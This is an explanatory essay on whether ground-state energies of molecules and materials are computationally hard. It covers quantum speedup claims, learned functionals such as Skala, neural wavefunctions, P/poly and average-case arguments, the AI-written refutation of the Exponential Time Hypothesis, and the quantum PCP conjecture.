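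This is a stronger argument than pointing to molecules that nobody has solved, because it also covers classical algorithms that do not yet exist. But it concerns simulating a particular quantum method, and a classical chemist can look for another way to compute the same energy, as Chan's group did for the FeMo cofactor. The proof also does not show that any real molecule's ground state needs one of the hard conversions.

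Researchers building quantum computers have been cautious about claiming an advantage for ground states. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sorts problems by the strength of the case for a quantum speedup. Factoring is in the group with concrete instances on which quantum computers should outperform classical ones. Ground-state energy is in the less advanced group, for which finding suitable hard instances "remains an important next step". To move it into the same group as factoring, someone would have to identify molecules that a quantum computer could handle efficiently but no known classical method could.

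### Speedups where classical methods already work

Chan has also looked for quantum speedups on the problems that classical chemistry handles best. In *Framework for Robust Quantum Speedups in Practical Correlated Electronic Structure and Dynamics*, Chen and Chan (2025) aim to produce the same approximate answer as a classical method, but faster, rather than solve the Schrödinger equation exactly.

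They consider states in which at most three electrons at a time have moved to empty orbitals, leaving three holes behind. Describing such a state takes the positions of all six, or 18 coordinates. If correlations extend over a distance $L_c$, a classical computer may have to store about $L_c^{18}$ amplitudes, which a quantum computer can hold in superposition. For excited states of a crystal, whose repeating structure has a short description, they estimate a speedup of $L_c^{18}$. If the quantum computer must load a separate list of interaction coefficients for the whole system, the speedup falls to $L_c^{12}$. Doubling the correlation distance then multiplies the speedup by about 4,000, compared with about 260,000 for the crystal.

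Storing such a state for a system of a few thousand atoms with 100,000 orbitals takes 99 qubits, fewer than the 152 for the FeMo cofactor. The speedups are polynomial because the number of excited electrons stays fixed. They do not grow with the size of the system, since the classical methods already take time proportional to it. Like those methods, they also depend on correlations being local and a simple starting state being good enough. Leimkuhler and colleagues make similar assumptions in their algorithm for molecules with a spectral gap.

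### How common strong correlation is

Most research on quantum algorithms for chemistry has nevertheless been about strongly correlated molecules. According to Leimkuhler and colleagues, these are "only a small fraction of molecules at equilibrium geometries", meaning with the atoms in their resting positions. They cite earlier work but give no percentage. The broadest evidence is indirect. Chemists routinely use CCSD(T) on molecules at equilibrium, and it would give poor results if most of them were strongly correlated.

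A percentage would be hard to interpret because it depends on which molecules one counts. Small organic molecules vastly outnumber transition-metal clusters in most lists, but many catalysts contain transition metals. Counting molecules only at their equilibrium geometries also leaves out what happens during reactions, when bonds stretch and break and a weakly correlated molecule can become strongly correlated. Strong correlation could therefore be rare among all molecules but common in the reactions that chemists want to control.

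The boundary between weak and strong correlation is not sharp. The FeMo cofactor was one of the most strongly correlated molecules known, judging by the weight of its best configuration in the 2023 study. But Zhai and colleagues could describe each of its low-energy states largely by a single configuration when they used different orbitals for the two spins.

### The two-dimensional Hubbard model

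Some systems remain difficult after decades of work with many methods. The best-known example is the Hubbard model on a square lattice, which physicists use as a simplified model of copper-oxide superconductors. Classical methods handle it well when there is one electron per site, but it becomes hard when some electrons are missing, for example one in every eight. The remaining electrons can then form stripes of various widths, spread out evenly, or pair up into a superconductor.

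These states have very similar energies. In 2017 Bo-Xiao Zheng, Chan and colleagues compared several independent numerical methods at this filling and found that stripes had the lowest energy. Changing the stripe spacing altered the energy per site by only about a thousandth of the hopping strength $t$. In copper oxides, $t$ is around a third of an electronvolt, so the difference is less than a hundredth of a kilocalorie per mole per site. A method with an error ten times larger than this difference can easily give the wrong state as the lowest in energy, even though its total energy is accurate to about 1%.

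Small energy differences make the model demanding, but they are not evidence that the computation it requires grows exponentially. In the 2023 tests, the error per site at this filling fell as a power of the bond dimension. Chan writes on Quantum Frontiers that recent classical simulations show no exponential increase in difficulty as the lattice grows. The QMA-hardness proofs for the Hubbard model do not settle the question either, because the model of a copper oxide, unlike the instances in those proofs, has the same hopping and repulsion everywhere.

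## 2022 to 2026: learned functionals and wavefunctions under the hardness theorems

The calculation on the FeMo cofactor drew on decades of research into iron–sulfur clusters. A neural network can store such knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then answer quickly for a molecule outside its training set. It is not obvious how the hardness theorems apply to such a network. Schuch and Verstraete's theorem rules out an efficient algorithm for the universal density functional $F$, assuming that some problems in QMA have no efficient solution. But a trained network is an algorithm supplied with up to millions of weights, and those weights need not be efficiently computable.

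### Weights as advice

Complexity theorists call such stored data advice. A problem is in the class P/poly if an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time given an advice string of polynomial length. The string can contain anything, but it must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The table of ion arrangements described earlier and the weights of a network are both advice.

Suppose that for every problem size there were a network with polynomially many weights that computed $F$ for every density of that size, as precisely as the hardness proof requires. A computer with these networks could solve any problem in NP:

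1. It takes an instance of length $n$. NP lies inside QMA, so Schuch and Verstraete's reduction converts the instance into a system of electrons in a magnetic field, with two thresholds for the ground-state energy.
2. It loads the network for a system of that size. The reduction takes polynomial time, so it can produce only polynomially many sizes, and the networks for all of them fit into one advice string of polynomial length.
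3. It finds the lowest total energy with the downhill search over densities, which calls the network polynomially many times.
4. It compares the result with the thresholds.

NP would then lie inside P/poly, and Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. That level includes claims of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that passes the test $\varphi(x,y)$", where the test is easy to run. A single program $C$ of polynomial size, with the advice built in, could then find a suitable $y$ for every $x$ that has one. The claim would therefore be equivalent to "there is a program $C$ such that $C(x)$ passes the test for every $x$". A faulty program cannot make a false claim look true, because the test checks each output. The same exchange of "for every" and "there is" reduces claims at higher levels to the second level.

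In this argument, the hierarchy collapses however the weights were obtained, no matter how long the training took or how capable the designer was. According to *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (2023), the definition of P/poly does not restrict how the advice is generated, and the class even contains undecidable problems. For example, one bit of advice for each length $n$ could record whether the $n$th computer program ever halts.

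Training examples are a weaker resource than arbitrary advice. A training set consists of inputs drawn at random from some distribution, with their correct answers. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) showed that every problem a computer can solve efficiently with such a set is in P/poly. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) proved that these problems form a strictly smaller class than P/poly if the distribution is fixed in advance or easy to sample from. If the distribution is arbitrary, the two classes are equal, but only because it can encode any advice string by making some inputs twice as likely as others.

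### Learning within a gapped phase

The P/poly argument does not rule out networks that are accurate for a restricted family of systems. Huang, Kueng and colleagues proved the first such accuracy guarantee for ground states in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (2021; published in *Science* in 2022). They considered lattice Hamiltonians $H(x)$ that depend smoothly on $m$ parameters $x$, such as coupling strengths. The terms act on nearby particles, and the spectral gap stays above a constant for every $x$, so all the ground states belong to one phase of matter.

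The training data are measurements of the ground states at $N$ random settings $x_1, \dots, x_N$. For each setting, an experimenter or a simulation measures every qubit along a randomly chosen axis. Averages over such records, called classical shadows, give any property that involves only a few particles. To predict the ground state at a new setting, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the records $\sigma(x_\ell)$:

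$$\hat\sigma(x) = \frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^N \kappa(x,x_\ell)\,\sigma(x_\ell), \qquad \kappa(x,x_\ell) = \sum_{|k|\le\Lambda}\cos\big(\pi k\cdot(x-x_\ell)\big),$$

where $k$ runs over lists of $m$ whole numbers. This amounts to fitting a Fourier series without its high frequencies. It works because the gap keeps local properties from changing abruptly as $x$ changes. For an average squared error of $\epsilon$, the number of examples is at most about $m^{c/\epsilon}$ for some constant $c$, so halving the error squares the bound.

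Lewis, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties*, reduced the number of examples needed by using the nearsightedness of gapped systems. A local property depends almost entirely on the parameters within a distance of about $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$, so the algorithm can learn many small functions instead of one large one. Wanner, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Ground State Properties*, made the number of examples independent of the system's size and proved the first such bound for a neural network. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023) replaced the assumption of a gap with the weaker condition that the state varies continuously with the parameters.

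| Result | Examples needed at a fixed error, for $n$ qubits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Polynomial in $m$ | Constant gap, short-range terms, uniformly random settings |
| Lewis and colleagues | Proportional to $\log n$ | Constant gap, known lattice geometry, few parameters per term |
| Wanner and colleagues, regression | Independent of $n$ | As for Lewis and colleagues, with the property to predict known in advance |
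| Wanner and colleagues, neural network | Independent of $n$ | As for Lewis and colleagues, with a smooth distribution of settings and successful training |
| *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* | Polynomial in $\log n$ for local properties | Continuity instead of a gap, few parameters in total |

The guarantees for gapped phases limit only the average error over all settings, so the prediction for a particular setting can be badly wrong. They also apply to properties scaled to lie between −1 and 1. When the total energy of a large system is scaled this way, a fixed error corresponds to a fixed fraction of that energy, which is much coarser than chemical accuracy.

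Huang and colleagues also proved that no efficient classical algorithm can match their guarantee without training data unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms. The proof uses a Hamiltonian whose ground state encodes the only solution of a logical formula and does not depend on $x$. Training data for this Hamiltonian already contain the solution, so the learner only has to copy it. But producing the data requires preparing the ground state, which is NP-hard in these instances. Huang and colleagues therefore do not regard the proof as a useful description of what data can do in practice.

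They therefore constructed a second family, based on factoring. A quantum computer can prepare its ground states efficiently, and a classical computer that cannot factor large numbers can learn to predict their properties from the measurements. Data can thus let a classical computer do things it otherwise could not, though this family is contrived too.

### Microsoft's learned functional

Chemists mostly use machine learning to approximate the exchange-correlation energy, the unknown part of $F$ in Kohn and Sham's method. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional developed at Microsoft. Its current version has 385,217 parameters, or about 1.5 megabytes. The network takes the density and a few related quantities at each point of a grid as input, and passes information between distant points through a coarser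 grid centered on the atoms.

Skala uses the same parameters for molecules of every size, so it is a single fixed program, and Schuch and Verstraete's theorem applies to it without the argument about advice. Unless P equals NP, Skala must fail for some densities. The practical question is whether chemists ever encounter those densities.

The training set contains about 400,000 energy differences, most calculated at CCSD(T) accuracy. Luise and colleagues removed every molecule with more than two atoms that also appears in either of their two main test sets. The first, GMTKN55, covers reaction energies, barriers and weak interactions, mostly for elements outside the transition metals. On this set, Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best hybrid functional tested. Hybrids include an exchange energy calculated from the orbitals, which made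 them three to six times slower to evaluate than Skala.

The second test set, W4-17, contains the energies needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms. For the 183 molecules without strong correlation, Skala's average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole, within chemical accuracy. For all 200 it was 1.23, which implies an average of about 4.6 for the other 17. The large set of atomization energies used in training contains no strongly correlated molecules. The training data on transition metals are limited to minimal information about single atoms. In a first test on transition-metal compounds, Skala performed about as well as established functionals.

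*Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) criticizes Skala because it gives up some exact mathematical constraints and, unlike the exact functional, depends on atomic positions. The paper develops a functional without this dependence that is meant to work for both molecules and reactions on metal surfaces. It also notes that, as of August 2026, Skala did not yet support periodic systems such as crystals. A month later, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) described a version for condensed-phase calculations.

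### Neural wavefunctions

A network can also represent a wavefunction. It takes a configuration $x$ of the electrons and returns the amplitude $\psi(x)$. If a computer can draw configurations with probability $|\psi(x)|^2$, it can estimate the energy in a finite basis set by averaging

$$E(x) = \sum_y H_{xy}\,\frac{\psi(y)}{\psi(x)}$$

over the draws. Each row of the Hamiltonian has only polynomially many nonzero entries, so each $E(x)$ is quick to compute. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average. Since no state has an energy below the ground-state energy, this requires no reference energies from another method.

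Each molecule can have its own network here, so the weights are more like a proof from Merlin than like advice. If every ground state had a polynomial-size network that was easy to sample from, Merlin could send the weights, and Arthur could check the energy using an ordinary computer and random numbers. QMA would then equal MA, the version of NP in which Arthur may use random numbers. Most theorists doubt this, so they expect some ground states to have no such network. Even when a small network exists, finding its weights can be hard, as it is for Hartree–Fock orbitals.

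Early neural wavefunctions needed new training for every molecule, which could take as long as a coupled-cluster calculation or longer. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry*, describe Orbformer, a 2025 model by Adam Foster and colleagues that shares training across many molecules. Foster and colleagues pretrained it on 22,000 structures, including some with partly broken bonds, and it needs only a short adjustment for a new molecule. They tested it on breaking bonds and on Diels–Alder reactions, which join two molecules into a ring, and reported errors that converged to about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Stretched bonds are strongly correlated, so Orbformer covers some of the chemistry that Skala's training set leaves out. But these molecules are small compared with iron–sulfur clusters that have over a hundred electrons to correlate.

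Sargsyan and Hsu also cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, in which the energy error fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent that varied between systems, and dropped below chemical accuracy. This power law describes how much a larger network reduces the error for a given molecule. It does not describe how fast the network must grow with the size of the molecule, which is what the complexity theorems concern.

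### Hardness as an argument for learning

Sargsyan and Hsu, chemists at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, argue that machine learning should be the main way to develop new approximations. They reason from the hardness theorems that if no efficient algorithm works for every system, chemists should save computing time by storing specialized knowledge. Full configuration interaction stores no chemical knowledge and recomputes everything for each molecule. A complete table of answers would need almost no computation, but it would have to cover an estimated $10^{33}$ to $10^{60}$ drug-like molecules. Networks with $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters lie between these extremes, and they achieve useful accuracy because the energy depends mostly on each atom's surroundings and changes smoothly.

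They accept that real chemistry may be tractable without machine learning, since the theorems concern the worst case, but they consider learning the better bet given the uncertainty. If the relevant problems are hard, hand-made methods will fail and learning becomes necessary. If the problems are easier but have no simple formula, learning can find a good approximation. If a simple formula does exist, learning may help chemists discover it.

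The first case undermines the argument, because if the chemically relevant problems were QMA-hard, polynomial-size networks could not solve all of them either, by the argument about advice. Sargsyan and Hsu cite P/poly as the formal model of a trained network but do not discuss this limit. Learning has its clearest advantage in their second case, where an efficient method exists but is hard to find. The hardness theorems give no reason to think that chemistry falls into this case.

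Sargsyan and Hsu cite the history of density functionals as evidence that hand-made methods have stalled. Chemists have developed more than 400 functionals without converging on a general one. A 2017 study by Medvedev and colleagues found that the accuracy of calculated densities peaked around 2000 and then declined, even as energies kept improving. Sargsyan and Hsu say this record suggests that the relevant cases resist methods designed by hand, but does not prove that they are QMA-hard.

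A simpler explanation for even this weaker conclusion is that chemists had little data and used inflexible formulas. B3LYP, one of the most popular functionals, has three mixing parameters fitted to 116 data points. Skala starts from the same kind of easily computed quantities that chemists had used for decades, and does better with a more flexible formula and thousands of times more data. The record also covers only one kind of method. CCSD(T) handles most stable molecules, and Chan's group computed the energy of the FeMo cofactor model without a learned functional. Chemists can therefore have efficient methods for many of the cases they care about without a universal functional.

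Sargsyan and Hsu also cite protein structure prediction. Finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in general models, yet AlphaFold2, a network with about 93 million parameters, predicts most protein structures about as accurately as experiments. This is good evidence that a problem can be hard in the worst case but learnable for the instances that occur in nature. However, it supports the objection as much as the reply, because if a network of fixed size can quickly predict the structures of natural proteins, those proteins were already a tractable subset. Skolnick and colleagues attribute the success largely to recognizing known folds, since the database of experimental structures already contained nearly all folds of single protein domains. No comparable database exists for strongly correlated molecules.

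The claim that learned methods degrade gracefully is also doubtful. Sargsyan and Hsu themselves warn that networks can give confident wrong answers for unfamiliar molecules. They report that DM21, a learned functional published in 2021, often fails to converge for transition-metal complexes, where chemists most need better functionals. They regard this as an engineering problem, and Skala's better convergence on ordinary molecules gives that view some support.

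### Data for the difficult cases

AlphaFold2 learned from roughly 100,000 measured structures, whereas Skala's training energies came mostly from calculations of CCSD(T) quality, which are unreliable for strongly correlated molecules. A model generally inherits the errors of the calculations it is trained on. Luise and colleagues write that producing accurate data for strongly correlated molecules at scale will require scientific and computational advances.

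More powerful classical methods can supply some of the missing data, but slowly. The FeMo cofactor took 2.8 million core-hours. At that rate, computing 400,000 energies would take a million processor cores about 128 years. Smaller molecules need far less computation, and a network might need fewer examples, but a network trained on small strongly correlated systems would have to extrapolate to large ones.

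Sargsyan and Hsu expect quantum computers to provide reference energies for the difficult molecules and networks to generalize from them. At the 7.81 hours estimated for the FeMo cofactor, one quantum computer would need about 356 years to compute 400,000 energies, so the plan also depends on the networks learning from few examples. *Shadows of quantum machine learning* shows that if a quantum computer takes polynomial time to generate advice for a classical computer, the classical computer can use it to solve only problems that quantum computers could already solve efficiently. Reference energies generated this way could avoid an enormous amount of repeated work, but they would not make QMA-hard problems tractable unless BQP equals QMA.

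Neural wavefunctions could provide data without any reference energies. Their energies are upper bounds, apart from sampling error, so the network with the lower energy is closer to the ground-state energy. The size of the remaining error is unknown, and training can converge to the wrong state, as the renormalization group calculation for cytochrome P450 did.

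## What worst-case theorems leave open: typical instances, finite sizes and matter itself

Assuming a standard conjecture, a QMA-hardness theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that finds the ground-state energy of every system in a family, at every size, to a stated precision. It follows that nobody can model a particular material only if the material is one of the difficult instances, it is large enough for the difficulty to appear, and the question about it requires the stated precision. The material must also be in its ground state, because otherwise an experiment would measure some other energy.

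### From some instances to most

Average-case hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness. A problem is hard on average for a given probability distribution over inputs of each size if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable fraction of inputs drawn from that distribution. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a cipher is useless if only a few rare keys are safe.

For some problems, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. One example is the discrete logarithm, where the task is to find $x$ given $y = g^x$ modulo a prime. Suppose an algorithm succeeds for only 1% of the possible values of $y$. It can still be used to solve any particular $y$. Multiplying $y$ by $g^r$ for a random $r$ gives a uniformly random input, which the algorithm has a 1% chance of solving, and subtracting $r from a correct answer gives $x$. Answers are easy to check, so one can repeat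 this with new values of $r$ until an answer is correct, which takes 100 tries on average.

Nobody knows how to turn a molecule into a random molecule in this way, so that the energy of the first can be computed from the energy of the second. NP-complete problems probably have no such reduction. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in the 2000s that one would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, at least if it chooses all its random inputs in advance.

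An average-case theorem for chemistry would also need a probability distribution over molecules of every size, and there is no agreed definition of a chemically natural molecule. Jean-Louis Reymond's group has listed 166 billion possible organic molecules with up to 17 atoms other than hydrogen. But a finite list has no asymptotic difficulty, because a large enough table could hold all the answers.

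The theorem on random bits that an AI proved in November 2026 does concern typical inputs, but it limits how many bits an algorithm has to read. Any computer can read the short description of a molecule in full, and the difficulty lies in the calculation afterwards. The theorem follows from a statement about polynomials that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009. If a polynomial of degree $d$ in many bits takes values between 0 and 1 and has constant variance, some bit has an influence of at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ on it. The acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm that reads few bits is a polynomial of low degree, so an ordinary algorithm can read the influential bits one after another and predict the result for most inputs.

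### Random magnets

Theorists know more about typical instances of random models. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is an Ising magnet in which every pair of $n$ spins interacts with a random strength. Its energy is

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}\,S_iS_j,$$

where the $g_{ij}$ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For large $n$ the lowest energy is almost always close to $-0.763$ per spin, a value that comes from a formula Giorgio Parisi found in 1979. If an adversary chooses the $g_{ij}$, finding the ground state is NP-hard.

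When the coupling strengths are random, a crude method reaches about 83% of the optimum. It gives each spin the sign of the corresponding entry in the leading eigenvector of the coupling matrix, which yields an energy of about $-0.637$ per spin. Andrea Montanari showed in 2019 that a better algorithm almost always gets within any fixed percentage of the optimum, in time proportional to $n^2$. His proof assumes a property of the model's low-energy configurations that physicists widely accept.

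Finding a low-energy configuration is easier than proving that no other configuration has a lower energy. The largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix gives a lower bound of $-1$ per spin on the energy. The true minimum for typical instances is $-0.763$, but Afonso Bandeira, Dmitriy Kunisky and Alexander Wein gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can certify a bound much better than $-1$ for them. Similarly, the calculations for the FeMo cofactor gave a strict upper bound on the energy but no strict lower bound close to it.

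Exact answers can be hard to compute even for typical instances. David Gamarnik and Eren Kızıldağ proved that it is hard on average to compute the exact partition function of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a sum over all configurations that gives more weight to those with lower energy. Their proof embeds a worst-case instance among random ones, much as with the discrete logarithm. The argument relies on exact arithmetic and does not extend to approximate values, which are all that physicists usually want.

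In other random models, near-optimal configurations are hard to reach as well. If each term involves four spins instead of two, the low-energy configurations fall into separate clusters. Any two configurations close enough to the optimum either agree on nearly all spins or differ on many, with nothing in between. Gamarnik calls this the overlap gap property, and it defeats every algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. The argument goes as follows:

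- Take two independent random instances and turn one into the other by replacing the couplings a few at a time.
- Run the algorithm at every stage. Its output changes gradually, from a configuration suited to the first instance to an unrelated one suited to the second.
- At some stage the output must therefore differ from the original one by an intermediate amount.
- The gap also separates near-optimal configurations of different stages, so the algorithm cannot have been near the optimum throughout.

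The argument also covers some quantum algorithms. Edward Farhi, Gamarnik and Sam Gutmann studied the quantum approximate optimization algorithm, which alternates between two simple operations, on the problem of finding large sets of mutually unconnected vertices in random graphs. They proved that on graphs with many edges per vertex, it cannot exceed about 85% of the optimum if the number of rounds is below a small constant times $\log n$. In 2025 Eric Anschuetz extended the idea to random Hamiltonians with entangled ground states, showing that cooling, annealing and similar quantum methods fail on one such family if they run for less than a constant times $\log n$. This is a weak limit, because the natural logarithm of $10^{22}$, roughly the number of atoms in a gram of matter, is only about 50.

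Algorithms that are not stable can avoid the obstacle. Random systems of linear equations modulo 2, with equations such as $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$, can have an overlap gap, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Anschuetz also found that the obstacle is absent from the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev model. Each term in this model combines four fermion operators, like the repulsion term in the electronic Hamiltonian, but the strengths are random. Typical difficulty thus varies greatly between models that are all hard in the worst case. None of these models has the regularities of real molecules, such as orbitals that interact mainly with their neighbors.

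### When an asymptotic theorem begins to matter

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example of how little an asymptotic theorem can imply about inputs of practical size. OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate AI-written proofs on October 26, 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas whose clauses each contain at most $k$ variables, for any fixed $k$. Given $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, it counts the satisfying assignments in time

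$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The hypothesis required an exponent of at least $cn$ for some constant $c > 0$. In the new bound, the factor multiplying $n$ tends to zero, but slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, this factor is $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for $2^{100}$ variables. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper has the same bound, and OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a slightly slower version that also refutes the hypothesis.

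The constants make the algorithm useless in practice. By Szeider's calculation, even OpenAI's best version is an exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, or about $10^{39456}$. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above $10^{10000}$ variables. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method in today's practical solvers.

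The refutation still weakens a common argument, which combined NP-hardness with the hypothesis to conclude that a problem takes fully exponential time. NP-hardness now supports only the claim that the time grows faster than any polynomial. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. For an Ising model with $n$ spins, a fixed number of bonds per spin and couplings of $\pm1$, for example, a formula with a number of variables proportional to $n$ can express the claim that some configuration violates at most a given number of bonds. The new algorithm therefore finds the ground-state energy in less than exponential time.

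Even before 2026, some NP-hard problems could be solved in subexponential time. For $n$ Ising spins on a cubic lattice, one can find the lowest energy by adding one layer at a time and recording the lowest energy so far for each possible state of the latest layer. Each layer contains $n^{2/3}$ spins, so this takes about $2^{n^{2/3}}$ steps, well below $2^n$. The new algorithm does not make every NP problem subexponential. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating that problem into a formula adds too many variables.

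The refutation changes little for QMA, because the conjecture that BQP differs from QMA and the reductions that prove QMA-hardness both concern polynomial time. But it removes the support for some estimates of exactly how hard ground-state problems are. Gharibian, Le Gall and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Bounds on the Density of Low-Energy States of k-Local Hamiltonians*, cite a lower bound of about $2^{n/2}$ steps for a quantum computer to estimate the ground-state energy of $n$ qubits with three-body terms to a constant total error. The bound assumes a quantum version of the strong exponential time hypothesis, which in its usual form gives the same lower bound for satisfying formulas with large clauses. A quantum computer can run OpenAI's algorithm, so that assumption is false and the ground-state bound, which may still be true, no longer has a proof.

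The algorithm also does not lead to a faster method for general local Hamiltonians. One can express Arthur's check as a counting problem by summing the contributions of all paths through his circuit, but this takes a variable for every gate at which the paths branch. If there are $n^3$ such gates, the formula has at least $n^3$ variables, and a slightly subexponential search over them takes far longer than working directly with the $2^n$ amplitudes of the quantum state.

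Hardness theorems also become relevant only above some size. An ordinary computer can simulate a checking circuit that acts on 30 qubits, so the problem posed by a Hamiltonian that encodes one is easy. For a circuit of 10,000 gates that is too large to simulate this way, Kitaev's Hamiltonian has more than 10,000 qubits, and his general bound guarantees a promise gap of only about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ times the strength of a typical term. Other constructions may be more efficient, but nobody has shown that a hard instance can be as small as an ordinary molecule.

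### Energy in total and energy per particle

The hardness theorems apply when the total energy must be computed to within an error of at most one over a polynomial in the system's size or, for the copied systems described earlier, a constant. Many questions about materials can be answered with less accuracy. Graphite is more stable than diamond by about 0.45 kilocalories per mole of atoms at room temperature. Predicting which is more stable requires an error per atom well below that difference, but the total error may grow in proportion to the size of the sample. The competing stripes in the Hubbard model also differ by a fixed, though very small, energy per site.

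For lattices with short-range interactions, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the energy to within a constant error per particle. The algorithm divides a cubic lattice into blocks of side $\ell$ and ignores the bonds between blocks. If each bond has strength at most $J$, this changes the energy by at most $3J/\ell$ per site. The block size does not depend on the size of the lattice, so the time to solve all the blocks grows in proportion to their number.

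The argument proves that the difficulty does not keep growing with the size of the sample, but here too the constant is far too large for a practical calculation. An error of $0.01J$ requires $\ell = 300$, and each block then contains 27 million spins. Practical methods such as PEPS get much closer to the ground state with less work, but without a guarantee.

The argument does not carry over directly to electrons, because they repel one another over long distances. But in 1972 Elliott Lieb and Joel Lebowitz proved that in neutral matter made of electrons and nuclei, the energy per particle still approaches a limit as the sample grows.

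### The quantum PCP conjecture

The interactions in a local Hamiltonian need not be short-range in physical space. The qubits can form a network so well connected that cutting it into small pieces removes a large fraction of the bonds. For such networks, finding the ground-state energy to within a constant fraction of the total interaction strength is at least NP-hard. This follows from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the 1990s, which shows that any NP proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a constant number of its bits, chosen at random, will probably notice an error.

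Johan Håstad proved a sharp version for logical formulas with three variables per clause. A random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. It is NP-hard to distinguish a fully satisfiable formula from one in which no assignment satisfies noticeably more than seven eighths. If each violated clause adds one unit of energy, this is a local Hamiltonian problem whose promise gap is nearly an eighth of the number of terms.

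The quantum PCP conjecture is that estimating a local Hamiltonian's ground-state energy is QMA-hard even when the allowed error is a constant fraction of the Hamiltonian's norm, the precision defined in *Quantum PCPs*. If the conjecture is false because this problem is in NP, every local Hamiltonian has a short classical proof of its approximate ground-state energy, and entanglement matters only for finer details.

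Evidence against the conjecture comes from product states, which have no entanglement. If every pair among an even number $n$ of qubits has the Heisenberg interaction $XX+YY+ZZ$, the ground state has energy $-3/(n-1)$ per pair and the best product state has $-1/(n-1)$. For two qubits these are $-3$ and $-1$, so entanglement makes a large difference. For 100 qubits they differ by only 0.02 per pair, because a qubit cannot be strongly entangled with all of its 99 partners. Fernando Brandão and Aram Harrow proved in 2013 that product states approximate the ground-state energy well whenever each particle interacts with enough others, relative to the number of states it has.

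This rules out the most obvious way to prove the quantum PCP conjecture. Classical proofs of the PCP theorem start with a small promise gap and amplify it, for example by parallel repetition, which replaces groups of variables with single large variables. Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang (2026) write in *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* that, by Brandão and Harrow's results, parallel repetition cannot work for QMA-hard Hamiltonians unless the conjecture is false or QMA equals NP. Neither exception would help prove that the problem is harder than NP.

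The strongest evidence for the quantum PCP conjecture is the "no low-energy trivial states" (NLTS) theorem. A trivial state is one that a circuit with a constant number of layers can prepare from qubits all set to zero. Each term's energy then depends on only a few gates. After three layers of two-qubit gates, for example, a two-qubit term depends on at most 16 of the starting qubits. If every local Hamiltonian had a trivial state of low enough energy, Merlin could send the circuit and Arthur could calculate the energy on an ordinary computer. The conjecture would then fail unless QMA equals NP.

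Michael Freedman and Matthew Hastings therefore proposed in 2013 that some Hamiltonians have no such states. Quanta Magazine describes proving this as an intermediate goal toward the full conjecture. Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann and Chinmay Nirkhe proved it in 2022 using Hamiltonians from quantum error-correcting codes. For these Hamiltonians, preparing any state within a constant energy per qubit of the minimum requires a circuit whose depth grows with $n$.

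The NLTS theorem does not imply that these energies are hard to compute. The ground states are codewords with zero energy by construction, and they have short classical descriptions even though no shallow circuit prepares them. The Hamiltonians also cannot be built from short-range terms on a three-dimensional lattice, because combining the ground states of separate blocks would then give a low-energy state that a shallow circuit could prepare.

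The conjecture was still open in October 2026, when Bafna and colleagues published a partial method for amplifying the gap. The classical proof copies a solution into many large variables, but quantum mechanics does not allow the ground state to be copied this way. Their protocol instead identifies which terms the state violates and spreads only this classical information among many participants. The resulting Hamiltonian has two-body terms, and its number of particles grows only linearly with the original number of qubits.

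Their proof guarantees that every state in a no-instance violates a sizeable fraction of the terms, but it does not guarantee by how much. A state that violates every term with probability one in a million meets this condition and still has almost no energy. Kitaev's construction has the same weakness, because the ground state for a rejecting circuit lowers its energy by violating many propagation terms slightly. Bafna and colleagues also note that nobody has found quantum versions of other steps in the classical proof.

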